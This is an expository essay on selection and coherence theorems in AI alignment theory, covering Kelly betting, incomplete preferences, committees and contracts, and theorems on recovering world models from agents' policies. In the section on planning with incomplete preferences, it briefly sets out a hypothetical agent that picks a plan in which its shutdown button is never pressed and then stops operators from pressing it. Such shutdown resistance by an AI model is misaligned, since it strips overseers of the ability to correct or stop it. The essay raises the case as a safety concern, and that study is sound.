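Kelly's gambler shows that an optimum can be fairly broad without being robust to changes in the environment. When the chance of winning is 0.6, changing the stake from 20 percent to 15 or 25 percent lowers the growth rate only from 0.020 to about 0.019 per bet. But if the chance of winning falls to 0.55, the gambler's money stops growing at a 20 percent stake. At a 10 percent stake it still grows, at 0.005 per bet, although in the original game the growth rate is a quarter lower than at 20 percent.

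Wentworth expected broad optima because a search has to be able to find them. Natural selection and gradient descent cannot reach a design, however good, if every slightly different design performs badly. For a theorem about organisms, this means that most small mutations near the optimum should reduce fitness only slightly.

He expected robust optima because selection acts on only finite samples of the environment, such as the particular winters a population of animals lives through or the particular examples a network trains on. A solution that depends on the exact mix of conditions in one sample will tend to do worse in the next, so chance differences between samples should favor solutions that tolerate change, provided new samples keep arriving. A network that trains for a long time on the same small set of examples may instead memorize their peculiarities.

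Unlike premise 3 alone, both ideas build facts about the selection process into the theorem. But they only partly narrow the possibilities, because a problem may have many broad and robust solutions with different internal structures. Wentworth therefore looked for arguments connecting breadth to particular structures, especially modularity.

### Behavior and structure

Alignment researcher Adam Shimi distinguished behavioral conclusions, about what a selected system must do, from structural conclusions, about the parts inside it and how they interact. He thought the theorems that existed at the time established only behavioral conclusions. Wentworth wanted structural ones, such as that a system contains a separate world model with a known interface. These would be more useful for alignment, because engineers who know how a system works can better predict how it will fail.

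The Kelly criterion is behavioral. One gambler may stake 20 percent of his wealth after calculating expected logarithms, and another may do so because a friend recommended it. Selection by wealth favors neither, since they make the same bets. It can even favor a false belief. Consider a cautious gambler who always stakes half of what Kelly's formula recommends. If she correctly believes that her chance of winning is 0.6, she stakes 10 percent. If she wrongly believes that it is 0.7, the formula recommends 40 percent, so she stakes 20 percent and her money grows as fast as possible.

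LeBaron (2007) found a related effect in a simulated financial market. Selection by wealth led to the best forecasting parameters when all the investors had logarithmic utility, but to parameters far from the best with other utility functions. The basic point is old in economics. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) opens with a 1950 passage in which the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms survive by making profits, whatever reasoning or motives led to them.

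Shimi connected the two kinds of conclusion with two ways of describing selection. A *selection criterion* specifies which systems survive, for example those that nobody can exploit through a series of bets. A *selection mechanism* is the process that selects them, such as natural selection or the training of a network. Behavioral theorems usually start from a criterion, which researchers often find by working backward from the conclusion they want, so the criterion may already contain that conclusion. Richens and colleagues warn, for instance, that assuming an agent adapts its behavior well to every change in its world model comes close to assuming that it has a causal world model.

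For structural conclusions, Shimi thought researchers would need to study mechanisms, and that the theorems could only be probabilistic. Almost any mechanism will sometimes find an improvised solution that performs well without the expected structure. The most one could prove is that the great majority of the systems a mechanism finds will have it. He suggested several ways to argue for this:

- Show that systems with the structure are easier for the mechanism to find. A critic could answer by finding many systems without it that are just as easy to reach.
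- Show that most of the systems that perform well have the structure. A critic could answer that the mechanism doesn't choose evenly among them.
- Propose a way of sampling systems and show that the sample usually has the structure. A critic could compare the sample with what the mechanism actually produces.

Suppose 90 percent of the parameter settings that make a good delivery robot include a map. Training might still end up among the other 10 percent nearly every time, because it starts from particular settings and changes them gradually.

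### Checking a theorem on real systems

Shimi treated applying a theorem as a separate task from proving it. Anyone applying it must first show that the assumed kind of selection is taking place. In a comment on Wentworth's third post, Harris gave a short argument of this kind for trusting the probabilities implied by option prices. Traders earn more if they price options more accurately, and those who control most of the money have already been through many rounds of selection for high returns.

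The environment must also contain the situations that the theorem relies on. Shimi pointed out that a theorem is easier to prove for a wide variety of environments, because each can expose a different weakness, but it then applies only where that variety exists. Suppose a man prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples. A trader could take his money by charging a small fee for each swap around the circle. If nobody offers him those swaps, his preferences cost him nothing, and there is no selection pressure against them.

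Finally, someone has to decide what the theorem's terms refer to in the real system, such as which physical events count as bets or which part of a network counts as its memory. Shimi thought that most applications of theorems to the real world go wrong at this step. He had no general method for checking the choice and left the problem open.

Wentworth welcomed the analysis partly because Shimi's ways of attacking a theorem are also ways of testing one. Finding the predicted structure in a single trained system would be weak evidence, since it might have another cause, such as the network's design. A better test would change only the selection pressure. For example, researchers could train some robots in a town where roads often close and others in a town where they never do, then check whether maps are more common in the first group.

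## Theorems about goals: expected utility and its exceptions

Coherence theorems show that, under certain assumptions, an agent's strategy is dominated if no utility function fits it, meaning that some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Many arguments that advanced AI will behave like an expected utility maximizer depend on these theorems, and therefore on their assumptions.

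### From losses to utilities

A man who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples can end up with the fruit he started with, having paid a fee each time he swapped for one he preferred. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. No utility function fits his preferences, because it would have to give apples a higher number than pears, pears a higher number than plums, and plums a higher number than apples.

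Similar arguments apply to beliefs. Suppose a woman will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. To be safe from such offers, she has to set prices that behave like probabilities.

The *complete class theorem* concerns whole policies. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know whether the bridge is open. The bridge scores 10 if it is open and 0 if it is closed. The tunnel scores 5 in both cases, and the ferry scores 4 if the bridge is open and 3 if it is closed. The tunnel dominates the ferry, and no probability of an open bridge would make the ferry the best choice. The bridge is best if that probability is above one half, and the tunnel is best if it is below. The theorem shows more generally that if the agent can also choose among policies at random, a policy is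 undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the possible circumstances.

Wentworth and others found four assumptions behind such results doubtful:

- **A money-like resource.** The fees are a loss only if the man wants money and doesn't enjoy the trading itself. In a bacterium or a neural network, it is often unclear what corresponds to the money.
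- **No internal state that affects preferences.** The agent's choices depend on the options in front of it and not on how it got there.
- **Complete preferences.** Given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- **Outcomes the agent can bet on.** People's goals seem to concern much else.

### Markets and committees

Wentworth arrived at the second and third assumptions while trying to explain why markets don't act like a single investor. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he argued that a market generally has no single utility function because its behavior depends on how wealth is divided among its traders.

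Suppose Ann keeps 80 percent of her wealth in shares and Bo keeps 20 percent. If each has $100, they hold $100 of shares between them. If events have instead left Ann with $150 and Bo with $50, they hold $130 of shares, though prices and total wealth are the same. Someone who could see only the prices and the total wealth would see one market making two different choices in the same situation. Wentworth noted one exception, which is that a market behaves like a single expected utility maximizer if every trader follows the Kelly criterion.

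Economists call the general phenomenon the nonexistence of a representative agent, but the evidence for Wentworth's version is informal. A reviewer of the post reported searching the economics literature with Ryan Kidd, another researcher, and finding no sufficiently general proof, only a proof that a market's utility function could not have a certain restricted form.

Describing the system more fully often removes this dependence on history. Wentworth imagines a traveler who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If we treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states, the preferences no longer conflict. But the traveler can't swap one of these states for the other, so there is no preference between them. Similarly, the traders in a market won't spontaneously redistribute their wealth,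 so the market never chooses between two distributions. Internal state therefore leads to incomplete preferences.

A committee of two that trades only when both members gain shows how incomplete preferences can be safe from money pumps. The first and second members score option A at 2 and 1, option A+ at 2.1 and 1.1, and option B at 1 and 2.

| Committee has | Offer | First member's score | Second member's score | Decision |
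|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 1 → 2 | 2 → 1 | Refuse |
| B | A+ | 1 → 2.1 | 2 → 1.1 | Refuse |
| A | B | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | Refuse |
| A | A+ | 2 → 2.1 | 1 → 1.1 | Accept |

No single utility function u can explain these choices. The committee refuses to trade A for B or B for A, so u(A) would have to equal u(B). It accepts A+ in exchange for A, so u(A+) would have to be greater than u(A), and therefore greater than u(B). But then the committee would accept A+ in exchange for B, and it refuses. Still, nobody can exploit the committee. Every trade it accepts raises both members' scores, so no series of trades can return it to an option it gave up or leave it with one that both members like less.

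Wentworth showed that a committee that requires unanimity can represent any system's preferences over a finite set of options, as long as those preferences contain no cycles. The committee can have one member for each way of ranking all the options that respects the preferences. The members then agree on exactly the preferences the system has. Often a few members are enough. In the example, two are enough if one member ranks the options B, A, A+ from worst to best and the other ranks them A, A+, B. Mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number the *order dimension*.

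This result covers only choices without uncertainty. Wentworth conjectured that, under uncertainty, a committee of expected utility maximizers can represent any system that avoids exploitation, but he called this "a wide-open problem". He also guessed that humans behave more like a committee than like a single maximizer, which would fit the common experience of being torn between competing wants.

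The result also describes only behavior. One commenter worried that people who talk about "subagents" in the mind mean real parts, not just gaps in the mind's preferences. Wentworth replied with another conjecture, that evolution produces committee-like behavior mainly through committee-like structure. He reasoned that if a mutation changes one member of a real committee, the result is still a committee and still avoids money pumps, while a system that merely happens to behave like a committee would usually lose this property after a small change.

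### Are there any coherence theorems?

In February 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the results that AI safety researchers usually cite and argued, in *There are no coherence theorems*, that none shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

The best-known result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Independence requires that a preference between two options survives mixing each with the same chance of a third. Continuity rules out options so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of them outweighs everything else.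 The theorem does not show that an agent who violates these axioms will suffer losses or be exploited. The arguments about betting prices do concern losses, but they restrict only the agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Whether Thornley's title is true depends partly on definitions, since the complete class theorem does connect dominance with expected utility, given its assumptions. His more important claim is that nothing forces an agent to have complete preferences. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. The committee has one between A and B, since it won't give up B even for A+, which improves on A. In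 *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) worked out the exact conditions under which this kind of test reveals incompleteness. They concluded that the gaps it reveals need not be a problem for rational choice.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can still fall victim to a money pump if it chooses arbitrarily where it has no preference. It might swap A for B, and then B for A−, a slightly worse version of A. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. An agent following this policy that has given up A for B will refuse A− and keep B.

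If an agent has transitive preferences and knows which trades are coming, the policy will not force it to act against its preferences later. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because B is worse than A. This would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then both B and C would be worse than A, and the agent, knowing this choice was coming, would have taken A.

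Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness as a requirement of rationality, and Thornley notes that the book's arguments for the other three axioms depend on completeness. Gustafsson objected to policies like Thornley's, arguing that an agent choosing between B and A− has no reason at that point to avoid A−, because A is no longer available and its earlier availability should not matter.

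This may be a good objection to calling the agent rational, but it matters less for predicting what selection will produce. Selection acts on losses, and an agent that follows Thornley's policy avoids this loss, whether or not it has a good reason to follow the policy. But the policy requires memory, which might take substantial resources, and it requires the agent to foresee the offers it will get.

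### A contract between the members

Wentworth changed his mind about committees for a different reason, which was that their members could sign contracts. Nate Soares of MIRI had made this point in a conversation he later retold in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth and David Lorell developed the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

Their example is a shared pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. If they start with mushroom and someone offers anchovy and then pepperoni, they can skip the anchovy and take the pepperoni. In other runs, they start with anchovy and keep it. Before the offers begin, John could agree to accept anchovy in place of mushroom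 if David agrees to accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. Over many possible runs, they would then get about as much anchovy as before but more pepperoni and less mushroom, an outcome they both prefer.

Suppose the committee from the table starts with A or B, each with probability one half. It then receives one offer, which is B if it started with A and A+ if it started with B. Without a contract, it refuses either offer, and each member has an expected score of 1.5. If the members agree in advance to accept either offer, the committee ends with B or A+, each half the time, and each member's expected score rises to 1.55.

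The contract needs adjusting if one offer is rarer than the other. Suppose the offer of B comes only half the time when the committee starts with A. Accepting every offer would then give the first member an expected score of 1.8 but the second only 1.3. The members can fix this by tossing a coin when they sign to decide whether the committee may trade B for A+. The committee then ends with B as often as it did without the contract, and both members have an expected score of 1.525.

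Wentworth and Lorell argued that the same method works whenever a system prefers option A to option B but has no preference between C and either of them. If no such options exist, a utility function already fits the system's choices. They concluded that incomplete preferences are unstable, because systems that have them can gain by completing them. In markets, this means that either a representative agent exists or someone could earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

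They also listed several weaknesses. Their committee members consider the future when signing a contract but only the present when trading. The value of an option may also change as time runs out or new information arrives, and two members who disagree about which offers are likely may find no contract they both want. They suggested that a designer, evolution or gradient descent might adjust the preferences in advance, instead of the members. The argument then depends on whether that process can find the better preferences. Natural selection can't simply draw up a contract, and in markets the cost of writing and enforcing one may exceed the gain.

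### Planning with incomplete preferences

Sami Petersen replied in August 2023 with *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which proves that an agent can avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains without completing its preferences. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares whole plans, including what it would do after each chance event, and discards any plan that is worse than another available one. Later, when it has no preference between two ways of continuing, it rules out any that belonged to a plan it should have discarded.

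The plan of accepting both offers is better for both committee members than the plan of refusing both, so an agent with the committee's preferences would choose to accept both. The agent would get the gain from the contract without needing a permanent preference for B over A, and it could still take either if offered a choice between the two.

Petersen also asked whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, a process known as *trammelling*. He argued that an agent that knows what choices may lie ahead is like a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay when it started. When options appear that the agent had never considered, its earlier choices can close some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proved that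 this has a limit. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but not between groups, the number of options left open to arbitrary choice is always at least the number of groups. The proof covers only cases without chance events.

The dispute matters for safety because Thornley wanted to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that allow people to shut them down. An agent with no preference between being shut down now and later would have no reason to use resources to prevent or cause shutdown.

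In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the agent's actual behavior is what matters for this purpose. An agent that follows the rule might begin by picking a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it. In his view, Petersen had moved all the trammelling to the first moment. Petersen answered that the plans open to the agent at the start are a test of whether it has a preference at all. Petersen's theorems refute the claim that every agent with incomplete preferences must follow a dominated strategy, but they don't establish that an agent with such preferences will be easy to shut down. That depends on where the gaps in its preferences are and which plans are available. In 2025 Thornley developed the proposal further, suggesting that developers train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of equal length.

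### Utility maximizers without goals

Rohin Shah argued that even if the theorems did establish that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility, this would not mean they pursue goals in the worrying sense of steering the world toward particular outcomes. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs the argument in two steps. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, and some behavior is plainly not goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The first step relies on the same kind of trivial utility function that a rock maximizes. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, such a function ranks the history that actually happened above every other.

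When a commenter raised a similar worry about *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth answered that having no circular preferences is a strong restriction. He compared it to a property of the electric field around a fixed charge, where moving an electron between two points takes the same energy by every route. Most imaginable fields lack this property, just as most imaginable patterns of trading have no utility function.

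Both are right, but about utility functions with different inputs. Any observed behavior is consistent with a utility function that can depend on the entire history, but many patterns of behavior conflict with one that can depend only on which of a few things the agent holds. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) therefore considers only values over the state of the world at some final time. Suppose the delivery robot can reach either the depot or the garage by evening, wherever it starts. If it always parks in the depot after starting in the north and in the garage after starting in the south, no strict preference about where it ends up explains both choices.

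In his summary of Wentworth's first post, Shah wrote that coherence theorems can be useful but need another assumption, such as the existence of a resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. For example, if we know that a delivery robot values fuel only for making deliveries, we can conclude that driving in circles is a waste, but we can't conclude anything from the same behavior if the robot might enjoy driving in circles.

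In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) argued that coherence arguments still give some reason to expect goal-directed AI, because an agent that already cares about outcomes to some extent has a reason to remove inconsistencies that get in the way of those outcomes. But this pressure depends on what the agent cares about. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can also cover the agent's own actions, so a trading system might care about profit but also about never deceiving an auditor. The post argues that preferences about actions allow useful safety properties, and that systems with such preferences could in theory be as competitive as ones that care only about profit.

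These arguments shift attention from whether an AI system has a utility function to what that function is about. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales similarly suggests that it may sometimes matter more to work out what goals an AI system is likely to develop than to model its decision procedure.

### Goals as short descriptions

Wentworth hoped that information theory could provide a foundation for goals that doesn't rely on money. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more likely outcomes. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for the common letter E and four symbols for the rare letter Q. For an outcome x with probability P(x), the ideal length is −log₂ P(x) bits.

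Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) shows that one can turn any utility function over a finite set of outcomes into such a code. Give each outcome the probability P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

average description length = average of −log₂ P(x) = log₂ Z − expected utility

Since log₂ Z is fixed, raising expected utility by one unit shortens the average description by one bit. The probabilities here describe a world in which good outcomes are common, not the agent's beliefs. The agent acts to make the real world resemble that one.

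The delivery robot's on-time, late and lost parcels have utilities of 10, 4 and 0, so their descriptions are about 0.02, 6.02 and 10.02 bits long. The descriptions average 1.82 bits for the route that is sometimes late and 1.02 bits for the one that sometimes loses the parcel. The 0.8-bit difference matches the difference in expected utility.

The average length is also the sum of two parts. The first is the *entropy* of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are. The second measures how far their probabilities differ from those in the code. An agent can therefore shorten the average length by making outcomes more predictable or by bringing their probabilities closer to those in the code.

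When the set of outcomes is infinite, Z can be infinite too, which makes every description infinitely long. This happens, for example, if an agent wants as many paperclips as possible and there is no upper limit. Wentworth's answer was to compare descriptions only by their differences in length, which remain finite.

One commenter objected that calling this "compression" can be misleading. Suppose the world has 2^100 possible states, and someone hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Reaching a state they like narrows the possibilities only from 100 bits to about 99.58, however much they care about the difference.

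We can't infer much about an agent's internal structure from the equivalence, because its derivation doesn't involve an agent. The equivalence holds for a robot that plans its route, a robot that follows a fixed list of turns, and a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Wentworth therefore considered it a very weak selection theorem. He thought it might lead to better coherence theorems, perhaps with a physical measure of order in place of the dollars. Even then, a theorem would need further premises to show that a system contains a representation of its goal or a model of the world it acts on.

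## Theorems about world models

When people say that a delivery robot "has a model of the town", they may mean any of three things:

- The robot's behavior fits a model. Someone can write down beliefs and a utility function under which its choices would be the best ones. This is an *as-if model*.
- An observer can work out how the real town behaves from the robot's policy, by giving the robot many different goals and recording what it does. This is a *recoverable model*.
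- Some distinct part of the robot, such as a stored map, represents the town, and the rest of the robot consults it. This is a *separate model*.

An agent needs very little to have an as-if model. *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, points out that one may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to a policy of acting at random, which requires no knowledge. A recoverable model requires more, because the observer's estimates have to match the real town, but the robot might still never look anything up. Wentworth hoped to predict the third kind, a separate model, but most of the theorems proved so far show only that a recoverable one exists.

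### Memory that comes before the task

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. As Richens and colleagues explain, the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby count that policy as the model, so even a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens would qualify.

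Wentworth repaired the theorem in a 2021 post, *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, and called his version the "Gooder Regulator" theorem. In his setup, a system receives observations about a hidden state of the world and stores information from them in memory. It then learns which task it faces and must choose an action using only the memory and the task. If the system acts optimally on a rich enough set of tasks and its memory holds no more than it needs, the memory is equivalent to the posterior distribution, the probability of each possible state given the observations.

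Suppose Monday's traffic reports make it 60 percent likely that the bridge is open, and Tuesday's make it 70 percent likely. Later in the day, someone may offer the robot a bet that is worth taking only if the chance that the bridge is open is above 65 percent. The robot should refuse on Monday and accept on Tuesday, so its memory has to differ between the two days. If both days' reports had led to the same probabilities, no task would require different actions, and a memory that stores only what the robot needs would be the same on both days.

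The result depends on each assumption. If every bet broke even at 50 percent, the memory would only have to record whether the probability was above or below 50 percent. If the robot knew the bet in advance, it could store only whether to accept. If memory were unlimited, it could keep the raw reports and not work out a probability until someone offered a bet. The theorem also assumes that the memory is a distinct part of the system, so it describes what such a part contains but gives no reason to expect one. A posterior over states describes only how the world is now, so the robot would need something more to predict the effects of its actions.

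### Extracting a model from a policy

Richens and colleagues drop the assumption about memory and start from how well the agent performs. Their environments have finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed *transition probability*. For instance, the robot might have a 0.5 chance of getting straight across when it drives up to a swing bridge, because the bridge is open for a boat half the time. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other.

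A goal is a sequence of steps such as "reach the bridge at some point" and "be on the far side at the next moment", or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent receives a goal and acts on it without any randomness. If its failure rate is δ, then for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The theorem states that anyone who knows the policy of such an agent can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

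|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition probability of 0.5, a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the right-hand side is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075.

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. The robot can turn left and then get straight across the bridge on at most k of 50 tries, or turn right and then get straight across on more than k of 50. Each try takes two steps and the opening turn takes one, so each goal has a depth of 101. The opening turn shows which result the robot is aiming for. "More than k" is the better choice when k is small, and "at most k" is better when k is large. If the true probability of getting straight across is 0.5, the chances for middle values of k are as follows.

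| k | At most k crossings | More than k crossings | Better opening turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.336 | 0.664 | Right |
| 24 | 0.444 | 0.556 | Right |
| 25 | 0.556 | 0.444 | Left |
| 26 | 0.664 | 0.336 | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 25, which gives an estimate of 25/50 = 0.5. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must also switch there, because the worse turn at k = 24 or 25 has only 80 percent of the best chance of success. The general bound of 0.075 is quite loose in this example.

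The bound is least informative about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the same depth and failure rate allow an error of 0.015, which is larger than the probability. A robot could satisfy the theorem's assumptions without learning that the bridge fails one time in a hundred.

Under the formula, greater goal depth can also compensate for a higher failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent gets the same bound of 0.075 if it keeps this up on goals of depth 901. But Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that any suboptimal agent that chooses actions using only the goal and the current state will exceed any given failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. One therefore can't assume that such an agent's failure rate holds at whatever depth the desired accuracy requires.

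### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also proved a negative result. If every goal concerns only what happens immediately after the agent's first action, and the agent is optimal on all such goals, its policy does not constrain any single transition probability.

If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, including this agent's, whatever the probabilities of those effects. The agent's choices do show which action is more likely to reach a given state, but not how likely each action is to reach it. A robot that turns left because left is more likely to work might be comparing 0.9 with 0.8, or 0.02 with 0.01.

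### The extraction experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, and then used the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities. With goals up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. For the most-trained agents, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. The remaining error probably comes from mistakes in what the agents had learned, which deeper goals can't remove.

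Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The extraction still worked because their average failure rate was low. But each agent had learned an explicit model from the data and used it to plan, although the extraction procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover a model from a policy that plans with one, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model ends up with a recoverable one.

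Richens and colleagues note that the theorem proves the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The recovered model describes the real environment, and may differ from the agent's own model of it. If we assume instead that the agent performs nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its errors, but we have then assumed that the agent has a model instead of proving it.

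### Competence in patches

Real agents tend to be good at some things and hopeless at others, so a single failure rate for all goals may describe them badly. Lu and colleagues therefore give a guarantee for one transition at a time. If the agent's failure rate δ is below one half on a set of goals that depend only on the transition in question, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ ( 1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ) / (1 − 2δ)

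When δ is small, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. In one comparison at n = 100, this formula gave an error bound of 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original.

The tester needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions qualify, so the method is a way to audit an agent in a world the tester already understands. In a maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the audit, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and a sheet of paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent often got stuck going in circles.

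Another theorem is that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behavior would count as good performance. An as-if model, meaning one that makes sense of an agent's behavior, may therefore be wrong about the world, and only evidence that the agent actually succeeds rules this out.

### From regret to wrong bets

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent does well on every goal and never acts at random. Nayebi assumes only that it does well on average, allows it to act at random, and presents the results as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. Regret here is the share of the best achievable chance of success that the agent gives up.

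Everything rests on a simple calculation about bets. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the agent picks the wrong side with probability w. Its chance of winning is

0.8(1 − w) + 0.2w = 0.8 − 0.6w

It gives up 0.6w out of a possible 0.8, so its regret is 0.75w. An agent that bets wrongly a tenth of the time has a regret of 0.075. We can also run the calculation backward. If we measure a regret of 0.075 on this bet, the agent must be picking the wrong side a tenth of the time. In general, if the better side wins with probability ½ + m, then

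regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

This tells us very little when a bet is close to a coin flip. If the better side wins with probability 0.51, an agent that always picks the wrong side has a regret of only about 0.039. Nayebi therefore considers bets with a margin of at least γ. On those bets, w is at most the regret divided by c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). If γ is 0.3, c is 0.75.

To recover transition probabilities, Nayebi uses the same kind of either-or goal as before. Since the agent may now randomize, the observer records how likely it is to choose "more than k" for each k and adds these probabilities up. The total estimates the point at which an optimal agent would switch. If the average regret over all such goals with N attempts is δ̄, the average error in the estimated probabilities is at most

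t/√N + δ̄/c + a term that shrinks like 1/N

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). With a margin of 0.3, t is 2. For 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.03, the bound is 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, plus the small last term.

More attempts reduce the 0.02 but not the 0.04, which remains because the assumption is weaker. However many attempts the goals involve, an agent with low average regret may be accurate about most transitions and badly wrong about a few. The guarantee covers only the average transition, so we can't use it to determine whether the agent understands the one bridge we care about.

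Even perfect transition probabilities don't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose that in two towns the bridge and the tunnel each get the robot there on time on half of all days. In one town both routes are clear on the same days, while in the other exactly one of them is clear each day. If the robot takes the tunnel and arrives on time, it would also have been on time by the bridge in the first town but not in the second, even though the transition probabilities are identical. Nayebi uses a pair of models with this structure to prove that one can recover what an action will do from the agent's choices, but not in general what a different action would have done.

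### When the agent can't see everything

These results assume that the agent sees the exact state of its environment. Usually it doesn't, and then two environments with different hidden states may produce the same observable successes and failures. Nayebi therefore changes the definition of a world model so that it only has to predict observations, not describe the hidden states.

A *test* is a sequence of actions and an event the agent might then observe, such as "drive to the river, turn left, and see a green light". Each test becomes a bet in which the agent reports yes or no, carries out the actions, and wins if the report was right. The report has no effect on the environment. Low average regret again implies few wrong bets, except on tests whose outcomes are close to a coin flip. Suppose the average regret is 0.03 and half of the tests have a margin of at least 0.3. Then the agent bets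 wrongly on at most 0.03/(0.5 × 0.75), or 8 percent, of that half.

But these bets don't reveal the probabilities. Suppose the bridge is permanently either open or closed, and the robot can't yet see which. In one town the chance that it is open is 0.6, and in another it is 0.9. A robot that bets optimally will bet on "open" in both. It will also give the same answer in both towns to every other question that depends only on the bridge, so you couldn't tell 0.6 from 0.9 even from a complete record of its bets. Nayebi proves this with an example of essentially this form.

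Varying the odds solves this problem. In a *threshold bet*, the agent chooses between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. Suppose the test succeeds with probability 0.72 and there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An optimal agent prefers the test to only the seven lotteries with chances up to 0.65, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7, for the test's probability of success.

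For K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error of such estimates is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the typical error can be up to 0.05 if there is no regret and about 0.11 if the average regret is 0.005. With a single lottery at even odds, it can be 0.5 even if the agent never makes a mistake, which is the same problem that fair bets had. The earlier either-or goals didn't need lotteries because changing the number of crossings, k, already varied the odds.

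The observer has to repeat this for every test and every history of interest. Nayebi also shows how to recover a compact rule for updating the predictions after each action and observation. This requires that a finite set of core tests summarizes everything the agent needs to predict, that the predictions change linearly, and that regret is small enough.

### What the agent has to remember

The memory theorem uses the same arithmetic. In the earlier example of two journeys that end at the same street corner, suppose the bridge ahead is open with probability 0.8 after one journey and 0.2 after the other. If a robot whose memory doesn't distinguish the journeys always bets "open", its regret is 0 after the first and 0.75 after the second, an average of 0.375. If it tosses a coin, its regret is 0.375 after each. No way of betting gives a lower average, because any change that makes an error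 less likely after one journey makes it more likely by the same amount after the other.

So each time the robot's memory merges two histories that call for opposite, confident bets, its average regret is at least c/2. If this happens in a proportion q of cases, the overall average regret is at least qc/2. An average regret of 0.03 at a margin of 0.3 therefore means that the memory merges such histories in at most 8 percent of cases. This result is related to the Gooder Regulator theorem, but it doesn't assume that the agent is optimal or that its memory is as small as possible. It also reaches a weaker conclusion, that the memory must preserve certain distinctions.

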